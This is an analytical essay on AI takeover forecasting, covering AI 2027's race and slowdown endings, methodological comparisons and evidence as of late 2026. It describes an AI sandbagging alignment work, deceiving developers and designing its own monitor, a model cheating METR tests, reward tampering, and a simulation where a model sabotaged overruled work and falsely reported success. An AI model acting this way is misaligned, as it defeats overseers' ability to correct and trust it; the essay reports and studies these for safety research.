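The grader spent about an hour on the scores and relied mostly on intuition, so the totals are rough. The share of predictions that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader also had the impression that Kokotajlo did better on technical details than on effects on society. That matters because a takeover scenario also includes predictions about how companies, voters and generals will behave.

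The published essay stops before any takeover. In a later note, Kokotajlo explained that AI systems took over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he stopped because he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about. His record is therefore good evidence that he can foresee the direction of AI technology a few years ahead, but much weaker evidence about takeover, because he never published that part.

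### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method for a longer and more ambitious story, *AI 2027*. They started from the present and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and began again, many times. They first finished the ending in which AI takes over, then wrote a more hopeful one that branches off from roughly the same premises. Scott Alexander, who had earlier described the "ascended economy", rewrote the text in a livelier style.

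Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario. According to its *About Us* page, the team drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants, and hundreds of people reviewed the text. An outside company, FutureSearch, supplied independent forecasts. The team also published papers on computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security, so readers can look up the reasoning behind many of the numbers.

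For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and AI 2027 treats everything after that as much less predictable. It considers it plausible that the progress it describes for 2027 would happen up to five times slower or faster. The related tabletop exercise begins in April 2027 because that is the last point at which the story is meant to be anywhere close to a robust prediction. Players starting from there have reached very different outcomes. The AI does what people intend in only some games, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war.

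The title led many readers to think that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. The authors later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published the scenario, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance, were later. Suppose, for example, that someone gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and smaller chances to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029. Alexander's announcement of the scenario, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

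### From coding agents to a committee vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company focused on building AI that can do AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is a few months behind.

| Date in the story | System | Ability | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Writes code well if someone defines the task | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the best human research engineers | 3 times |
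| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Writes code better than any person | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any person | About 50 times |

At 1.5 times normal speed, OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 speed up progress only fourfold, because extra programmers are of limited use without enough computing power for experiments and good judgement about which ones to run. These figures cover only better algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of AI progress. If the other half, from additional computing power, continues as before, a fourfold speed-up in algorithmic progress makes overall progress about 2.5 times as fast.

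A large speed-up also can't continue indefinitely. If ordinary research would run into hard limits after five to ten years, research 100 times as fast would reach them after 18 to 37 days. Ord considers a similar course plausible, in which research speeds up dramatically and later levels off.

Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, which makes the American government more determined to win. By September, OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the research. Agent-4's training has rewarded success at difficult tasks, but has reliably rewarded honesty only where somebody could check. Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed at tasks and advance AI, and it treats its written rules as an ambitious chief executive might treat regulations. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain is about to let it design the next system, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to itself.

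OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4 when they add random noise to copies of it and the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated work. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After somebody leaks a memo to the press, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. AI 2027 considers it very plausible that in reality nobody would catch such a system.

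### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. It also designs much of the system that is supposed to monitor it. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could regain control, but hardly anyone notices because the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier.

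Agent-5 then tells American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons. China's AI says the same about America, and both countries let AI run more of their armed forces. The two systems arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the misaligned AIs' goals, though people believe it will serve both nations. In 2030, when Consensus-1 needs the remaining land for its factories, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

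In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers question isolated copies about their past work, the copies tell contradictory lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it has to reason in readable English, so people can see when it is plotting. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then. Researchers try many training methods, read the resulting systems' thoughts, and by January 2028 have found a method that produces the right goals.

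Meanwhile, the American government merges the leading AI projects. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, enough to regain the lead it lost by slowing down. It builds an aligned superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's AI, which is still misaligned, secretly makes a deal with the American system for a share of the resources in space. Most people become rich, but a very small group controls the AI systems. The AI Futures Project calls this part of the story a "committee takeover" in its summary. It isn't an AI takeover under Clarke and Martin's definition, because people still make the most important decisions. The AI Futures Project stresses that it is not recommending this path.

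The race ending gives a fairly complete answer to each of the four questions a scenario has to answer. Agent-4 has the wrong goals because its training couldn't distinguish honest claims from claims that looked honest. People keep using it because they fear losing to China. The AI systems gain power partly through deception and partly because officials find them extremely useful. By the time people might want to reverse this, AI systems run the monitoring, advise the government and control much of the military. Shulman had complained that the quiet takeover stories leave out the army, but in the race ending generals hand over their weapons because of the arms race.

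### The dispute over the timeline model

In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the team's model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. The model used the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. One version assumed that this length keeps doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

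This assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 10D, so AI can complete tasks of any length by a fixed date. Suppose D is 4.5 months and AI needs 10 doublings to become a superhuman coder. That takes about 29 months. If today's systems were about a thousand times worse, they would need 20 doublings, but this would take only 40 months. With ordinary exponential growth, the extra 10 doublings would add 45 months instead of 10. In this version of the model, the forecast therefore depends surprisingly little on how capable AI is now.

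titotal argued that neither theory nor past data gave much support for such a curve. The critique also found places where the code didn't match the team's description, and a published graph that didn't show what the model actually produced. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, accepted several of the errors and corrected them. But he defended accelerating growth, partly because the skills needed for a one-year task may not be very different from those needed for a two-year task.

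This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't support the 10% figure. The team has since replaced the model. The criticism seriously weakened the claim that detailed modelling supported a date as early as 2027. It weakened the story much less, because Agent-4 could deceive its developers in 2035 just as well as in 2027.

### Doubts about the goals, the politics and the ending

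The story also depends on Agent-4 having goals that it will pursue against its developers' wishes. Readers who find Belrose and Pope persuasive about scheming will doubt this step, and Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that their account of what happens inside these systems is speculative. They also treat 300,000 copies as a single agent, on the grounds that the copies are far more alike than the members of any human organisation. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, but the group protects itself and tries to expand, much as a company does. The copies' similarity makes cooperation easier, but in the slowdown ending they contradict one another as soon as people isolate them. Ordinary security measures that limit communication between copies might therefore prevent much of the plot, if companies adopted them early enough.

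The politics is easier to doubt. For most of the story, two governments and two AI projects make all the important decisions. American officials reject a treaty even when China offers large concessions, and other countries hold summits and protest. The slowdown ending requires leading companies to accept a merger and China not to go to war over its growing disadvantage. The team's own tabletop exercises show how easily players choose differently. But the race ending mainly requires the leading project to continue despite ambiguous evidence, and competition could cause that in many other political situations.

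Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that the race ending gives attackers extraordinary technology while defenders gain very little. He argued that a world that can cure most diseases should also be much better at stopping an engineered epidemic. A partial answer is that, in the story, the attacker by 2030 runs the factories and advises the governments that would have to build the defences. That answer holds only if nobody else has capable AI they can trust. If several countries had such systems, Consensus-1 would find it much harder to disarm everyone unnoticed.

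### How has the forecast fared?

The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The group later put the figure nearer 75%. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. That would happen around March 2028 at 65% of the scenario's pace (35 months) and around November 2027 at 75% (31 months). These dates depend on the ratio staying constant, which is doubtful because progress in the scenario speeds up sharply once AI automates research.

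The team's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was late 2029. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median to mid-2028 and reported that Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from five and a half months to about four.

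Part of Kokotajlo's change came from a lower threshold. He had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but the performance of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, persuaded him to reduce this to one year. Reaching the lower threshold takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, which saves a little over six months at his new rate. The adjustment may be right, but it reflects his judgement of how good a system must be, whereas researchers can measure the doubling time.

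Even with dates, people disagree about what counts as a miss. In a discussion of the 2025 grading, a critic brought up continual learning (AI that keeps learning while people use it). An author replied on behalf of the AI Futures Project that the scenario doesn't include this until early 2027. Another reader couldn't tell from the website when the team expected OpenBrain to release its first two models. The team is also judging its own work, although it has published its reasoning and offered to pay people who find errors.

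All these checks measure the pace of AI progress. As of October 2026, no grading has tested the takeover itself, because the events that would test it don't begin until 2027 even in the original story. Those events include an AI system secretly designing a loyal successor, and AI systems in rival countries conspiring against their governments. Evidence about pace can raise people's estimates of takeover without showing how likely fast progress is to lead to it. Suppose two people both raise their estimate of very fast AI progress from 30% to 60%. If one thinks such progress would lead to takeover 10% of the time and the other 70%, the first person's estimate of takeover by this route rises from 3% to 6%, and the second's from 21% to 42%.

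Collier found the second half of *AI 2027* implausible but was troubled by how accurate Kokotajlo's earlier essay had been. Kokotajlo told Collier he thought his record should give the new scenario some credibility, but that its events were probably harder to predict. The earlier essay covered the change from systems that predict text to systems that reason and act as agents, while *AI 2027* adds continual learning, completely new designs and an intelligence explosion.

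### Other dated scenarios

The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for high-quality alternatives. It said that some earlier stories would have qualified, including Clymer's, which also ends in an AI takeover, and *A History of the Future*, which the blogger L Rudolf L published in early 2025. L Rudolf L's story runs to 2040 and moves more slowly, especially on robots and factories. In it, AI systems mostly do what their owners want, but people lose economic importance as AI takes over their work. The story is close to a version of gradual disempowerment with dates, though the owners of AI keep much more control than they do in the Production Web.

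Citrini Research, which writes about financial markets, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* in February 2026, written as a report from June 2028. In the scenario, AI agents work as well as investors had hoped, so companies replace large numbers of office workers. Those workers spend less, other companies lose sales and cut costs by buying more AI, and the damage spreads to the financial system. No AI system has bad goals or seeks power. A reader could accept most of the technical progress in *AI 2027* and still expect this crisis, or the slower decline in *A History of the Future*, instead of a takeover.

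An earlier forecast with dates, the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicted AI able to do the work of human researchers by 2027. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that openly available models would fall far behind. If such models stay close to the leaders, a scenario in which two projects decide the outcome becomes less plausible, but more groups could make a dangerous mistake. In April 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that his team was mostly working on its "next big scenario".

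## How do the methods compare?

Critics could grade Aschenbrenner's predictions after two years because he had attached dates to them. Nobody can grade Critch's Production Web in the same way, but it explains much more fully why sensible managers might hand over control to AI. The table compares five ways of studying takeover.

| Method | What it makes explicit | What it hides | How it could be shown wrong | What decision it helps with |
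|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated story | Why each event leads to the next | How likely the story is, and how long people have to react | A step doesn't follow, or people would have an obvious reason to stop | Which dangers deserve research |
| Dated story | The order and speed of events | Which dates are well supported and which are guesses | A date passes and the event hasn't happened | When safeguards have to be ready |
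| Table of assumptions | What several stories share and where they differ | The causes that link one column to another | A story turns out not to need a condition listed for it | Which policies would help in several scenarios |
| Argument from premises | Everything that must be true, and how likely the author thinks it is | Routes that skip a premise | A premise turns out to be false | How much to spend on the risk, and which disagreement to study first |
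| Fault tree or causal map | Several routes to the outcome, and causes they share | People's motives, and any cause the analyst didn't think of | A failure happens by a missing route, or a gate is of the wrong kind | Which safeguard to add first |

An argument with a false premise fails, but its conclusion may still be true. The overall probability is even harder to test. Carlsmith's original estimate implies a 95% chance of no catastrophe by 2070, and Kokotajlo's implies a 35% chance. If no catastrophe happens by then, that would favour Carlsmith's estimate by a factor of less than three, and the evidence would come too late to be useful.

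### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story can never make the story more probable. Every future in which an AI company ignores a warning and then loses control is also a future in which the company loses control. But the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely.

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and chose whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, but 85% chose it. The extra detail makes the statement sound more like Linda.

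The same thing happened with forecasts. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The average estimate was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake.

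Experts made the same mistake in a similar test at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, which had 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension at 0.47%, more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen. A reader of a takeover story could make the same mistake by thinking mainly about how easily an AI system would win if it already ran the army.

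The experiments don't show how common the error is, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce it. The invasion may also have made the second group of forecasters think of a cause that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. A takeover story can likewise alert readers to a cause they had overlooked, but they should still consider takeover in general at least as probable as the story.

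Asking about the parts of a scenario separately can reduce errors. When 147 students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% wrongly gave the second a higher figure. The error rate fell to 31% in a group that first estimated the share of men over 55, to 25% in a group that gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% in a group with both changes. This supports methods like Carlsmith's, although long chains of premises may make an outcome look too unlikely.

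Stories can also make people underestimate a risk. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging by scenarios makes outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than equally probable outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. Someone who reads only about Sable's plan might therefore overestimate the chance of that particular takeover but underestimate the chance that safety measures fail in some way. A fault tree is a good remedy because it shows the other ways they could fail.

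### One story for many outcomes

Scenario writers can accept all this and reply that they never meant the details literally. Christiano called any precise vision of catastrophe highly unlikely. His main claim in *What failure looks like* was more general. He argued that if training often produces influence-seeking systems and people can't weed them out, things will probably go badly. If a story has a 0.5% chance of coming true exactly as written, then 40 equally likely, mutually exclusive variations with the same ending have a 20% chance between them.

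A commenter on the post doubted that one story could cover most of the risk, and listed others. In one, AI-driven propaganda makes everyone effectively insane. In another, some countries let AI-run companies merge until a single AI controls a whole economy and turns against people. Christiano considered the merging companies a variation on his broad outline, but classed the propaganda as a separate problem. The commenter still worried that readers would remember a vivid story and think it was the main danger, or the only one, unless the author strongly emphasized that it was one of many.

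Christiano's reply works if the author says which details can change without affecting the ending, as Critch did by telling the Production Web three times with the roles changed. The reply works less well for the race ending of *AI 2027*, which depends on a single committee vote. Even if the reply is right, it doesn't resolve the commenter's worry about what readers remember. A short list of different stories would probably help more than a disclaimer.

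Detail is still useful. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, even though it is less likely to be right. A scenario that names the kind of company, the kind of failure and the missed warning gives a regulator something to look for.

### The Production Web in five forms

Critch presented the Production Web as an undated story in which competing automated companies gradually use up what people need to live. The story format let him show why managers, workers and courts all go along. Because the story describes people's decisions, readers can ask whether anyone would really make them. Christiano did so when he asked at what point a well-aligned company would start to act against its own shareholders. That question would be much easier to miss in a diagram with a box labelled "companies ignore human needs".

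Dates would show how many chances people had to stop the process. Suppose companies begin replacing their managers at the start of 2028, and by the start of 2036 nobody can shut those companies down. Americans would elect a president twice and a House of Representatives four times in those eight years, so the story would have to explain why none of those elections produced a government that acted. Critch's Flash Economy takes about two years, so it has to explain this for only one House election.

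Clarke and Martin's table compares the Production Web with similar stories, which makes it easier to see which remedies would help in each. The Production Web shares gradual progress, many systems and outer misalignment with Part I of *What failure looks like*, but it has stronger competitive pressure and a cruder training objective. An agreement that eased competition should therefore help in both, and probably more in the Production Web. A test for hidden goals would be valuable against the influence-seekers of Part II, but would do little in the Production Web, because its companies pursue production openly.

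Written as premises, the argument might look like this, with invented probabilities that each assume the earlier premises are true:

1. Automated companies become able to supply one another with everything they need (80%).
2. Companies that keep people in charge lose out nearly everywhere (50%).
3. The automated companies keep expanding even when this harms their own shareholders (20%).
4. Governments fail to stop them in time (40%).

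Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives 3.2%. Someone who agreed with Critch might put the third premise at 60%, which raises the product to 9.6%. Christiano and Critch could agree on everything else and still differ by a factor of three, so more evidence about the third premise would help most.

A fault tree shows that the fourth premise hides several routes. Governments might fail because their citizens depend on the companies for food, because the companies can defend their factories, or because countries can't agree to act together. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

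1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66,

which is well above the 40% in the list. The tree also shows that a perfect international agreement would remove only one of the three routes. But they are probably not independent, because the companies that grow the food might also make the weapons. A causal map could show that connection.

Critch's central idea is that competition leads to automation, which makes competition faster, which leads to more automation. The story explains this best. The tree doesn't represent it very well because a fault tree has no natural place for a process that keeps itself going, and the premises don't represent it very well either. It therefore makes sense to start with the story and use the other methods to find what it omits.

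### Planning for several futures

Governments and companies also use scenarios to plan, for example in energy and defence. Planners describe several contrasting futures and check how a policy would perform in each. They choose futures that would test the policy in different ways, whether or not any of them is the most likely.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used this approach in *The future of AI*, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues. It presents five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off, each with two endings. The scenarios are arranged along two axes: whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress stays gradual, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete.

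The axes simplify a longer process. CFG began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, it discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It then grouped the rest and revised the results with comments from 20 outside experts. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse because it thought futures with misuse were more relevant to policy, not because it considered the others unlikely. It also considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, so the number of endings that contain a takeover doesn't indicate how likely takeover is.

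Only one of the ten endings is plainly an AI takeover. In "Loss of control", the second ending of Take-off, AI systems with different hidden goals wait until they control critical infrastructure, then kill or blackmail leaders around the world. They build a joint successor that pursues a compromise between their goals and leaves people comfortable but powerless in protected zones. The other ending of Take-off is harder to classify, because AI systems run most organisations and no longer act only in human interests, but they consult people, and most people live well.

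The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that officials developed in 2023. They started with five major uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. They cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. The new edition has six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. It gives no likelihoods. It assumes no new action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

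Takeover risk is clearest in the fifth scenario, Take-Off. By 2030, the leading AI system has concealed goals, resists human control and runs critical systems, while officials dismiss warnings because of an arms race. The main narrative stops before a completed takeover, and a threat to human existence appears only in the outlook to 2040, as the most extreme possibility. Two other scenarios contain parts of the problem. In Open Frontier, rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown, though AI progress has slowed. In the outlook for Transformation Economy, people will probably lose influence as they delegate more decisions, even if AI systems remain secure.

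A department could use scenarios to test a proposed law that requires a person to approve every major decision by an AI system. The law might work well in Slow Burn, where AI has limited autonomy and skilled people still have better judgement. In Transformation Economy, people keep final approval but overrule the systems less and less. In Take-Off, they approve recommendations they can't fully understand, so everyone could obey the law and still have no control over the decisions. The department can find this weakness without having to agree on which future is coming.

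The department can't work out from the scenarios alone how much to spend on fixing that weakness, because it also needs to know how likely each scenario is. If a better safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage, but only in the Take-Off scenario, it is worth buying on average if Take-Off has more than a 2% chance of happening. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out estimates of likelihood, so the department would have to get one from somewhere else, such as an argument from premises or a group of forecasters.

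## Which assumptions have held up so far?

A department that wants to know how likely Take-Off is can at least check the scenario's assumptions against events. By late November 2026 there was evidence on most of the assumptions on which the takeover scenarios differ, although much of it came from the companies that build AI systems.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* bases its task lengths on a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. More recent estimates put the doubling time at around four months.

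The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has also risen steadily, by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Five points correspond roughly to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability, so these rates imply a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, respectively. That is fast, but neither series shows the sudden jump that Bostrom's scenario needs.

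The best evidence that AI has begun to accelerate AI research comes from one company. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and interviewed its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this number uncertain.

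The result calls for caution, partly because Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding can be consistent with METR's, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without training its models on more compute. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

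Outsiders can't settle the question, because they can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

Even a reliable figure of two wouldn't establish an intelligence explosion. Ord argued that an explosion depends on returns over the whole process, not on a comparison of two periods. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

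According to OpenAI's figures, the work done by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) rose 11-fold, from half a working day to 5.7 working days per researcher per day. Yet its capability index rose only about 17% faster than Epoch's longer-run trend. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and some of the work will only improve later models. Still, it fits the standard assumption that additional researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work.

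People also still direct most AI research and development. OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind its recent GPT-6 models came mostly from humans. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

In *AI 2027*, algorithmic progress runs at three times the normal speed in January 2027, which would make overall progress about twice as fast. Anthropic's October figure is therefore roughly three months ahead of the scenario, whereas *AI 2027*'s own grading put progress behind the scenario's schedule. The comparison assumes that points on a benchmark index measure the same thing as the scenario's "progress", which nobody has shown.

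### Tests and real work

Time horizons have become harder to measure as systems improve. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test to learn about hidden answers. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Counting runs with cheating as successes would credit the model with tasks it hadn't done, while counting them as failures could hide that it could do the tasks without cheating.

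METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

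Internal company data show similar unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update, estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Naam used data of this kind to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from test scores would give a figure 33 times as long as OpenAI's. If the length of real tasks AI can complete also doubled every four months, it would grow 33-fold in about 20 months, so the gap alone would only delay the scenarios that give dates. Naam's stronger claim is that this length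 is growing much more slowly than forecast. That is harder to establish, because researchers may give better agents harder or vaguer work, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the agents improved.

The evidence suggests that AI progress has been gradual but has recently accelerated. It also supports Ord's doubt that rapid gains in coding and mathematics would carry over to strategy and persuasion.

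### One leader or several?

Public models from different companies perform very similarly. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a test of long tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. The table comes from Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish account of the results.

| Model | Company | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 12% |
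| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.6% |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 9% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 2.7% |

GPT-6 Astra comes first if the three fields in which safety filters blocked some of the work are excluded. The lead also changes often. On the index of Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in early September, Claude Opus 5.5 had taken it by the end of that month, and Claude Fable 5.2 had taken it by late November. At a less expensive setting, Fable 5.2 was level with its closest rivals.

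Models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's and GLM, are further behind. The better of the two in the table completed fewer than half as many tasks as the leader. But downloadable models are close enough that many groups can keep working with fairly advanced systems.

This fits the scenarios with several competing developers better than those with a single dominant project. The main reason for doubt is that public rankings leave out unreleased systems. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, and METR's estimate of the company's acceleration relied partly on such models. Kokotajlo's scenario, in which one project pulls ahead, requires the leader to keep important discoveries secret. Companies are plainly willing to do that, but nobody outside them knows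 whether any lead is large enough for this scenario.

### What the experiments show about hidden goals

The claim that AI systems may have bad goals and conceal them was almost entirely theoretical when Christiano and Cotra wrote about it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 studies that have since tested parts of it. The paper takes eight properties from the literature on takeover and assesses whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

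A study that failed any question counted as "speculative". A study whose answers mostly called for caution counted as weak evidence for or against the property, and one whose answers were mostly reasonable counted as strong evidence. Some studies tested more than one property, so there were 25 gradings.

| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
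| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed score) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Overall, Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the evidence, not the probability. Ten artificial experiments could lead to the same rating whether the outcome they study is certain to happen or will never happen outside a laboratory. The rating therefore can't replace the 40% in Carlsmith's multiplication.

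One of the reward hacking studies is an example of weak evidence. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on, and some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of tests, but further training didn't eliminate the behaviour. The experiment shows that the behaviour can occur, but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

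The assessment covers only systems released up to mid-2025. It leaves out cases in which people hand over decisions without any system resisting them, so it doesn't apply to the Production Web or gradual disempowerment. It relies on influential studies, and this selection probably favours striking positive results. It also suggests that good evidence about the most dangerous properties may be unobtainable, since no responsible researcher would let a system make a real attempt to escape.

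The judgement on situational awareness is the least secure. Stricter scoring would change it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". Newer models also give some reason to doubt it. In one 2026 simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test.

### Sabotage in simulations

That simulation comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, in which Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in invented workplaces and deliberately searched for serious failures. In one case, a model works as a research agent on a project that will remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. The agent has objected, and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it arranged for the training to have no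 effect, reported success, and admitted the truth only when the leader asked directly.

Another model secretly interfered once in 20 runs, and the remaining ten never did. But most of those ten sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team about it. A model that never secretly interfered in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models, because they tested some more than others while developing the scenario.

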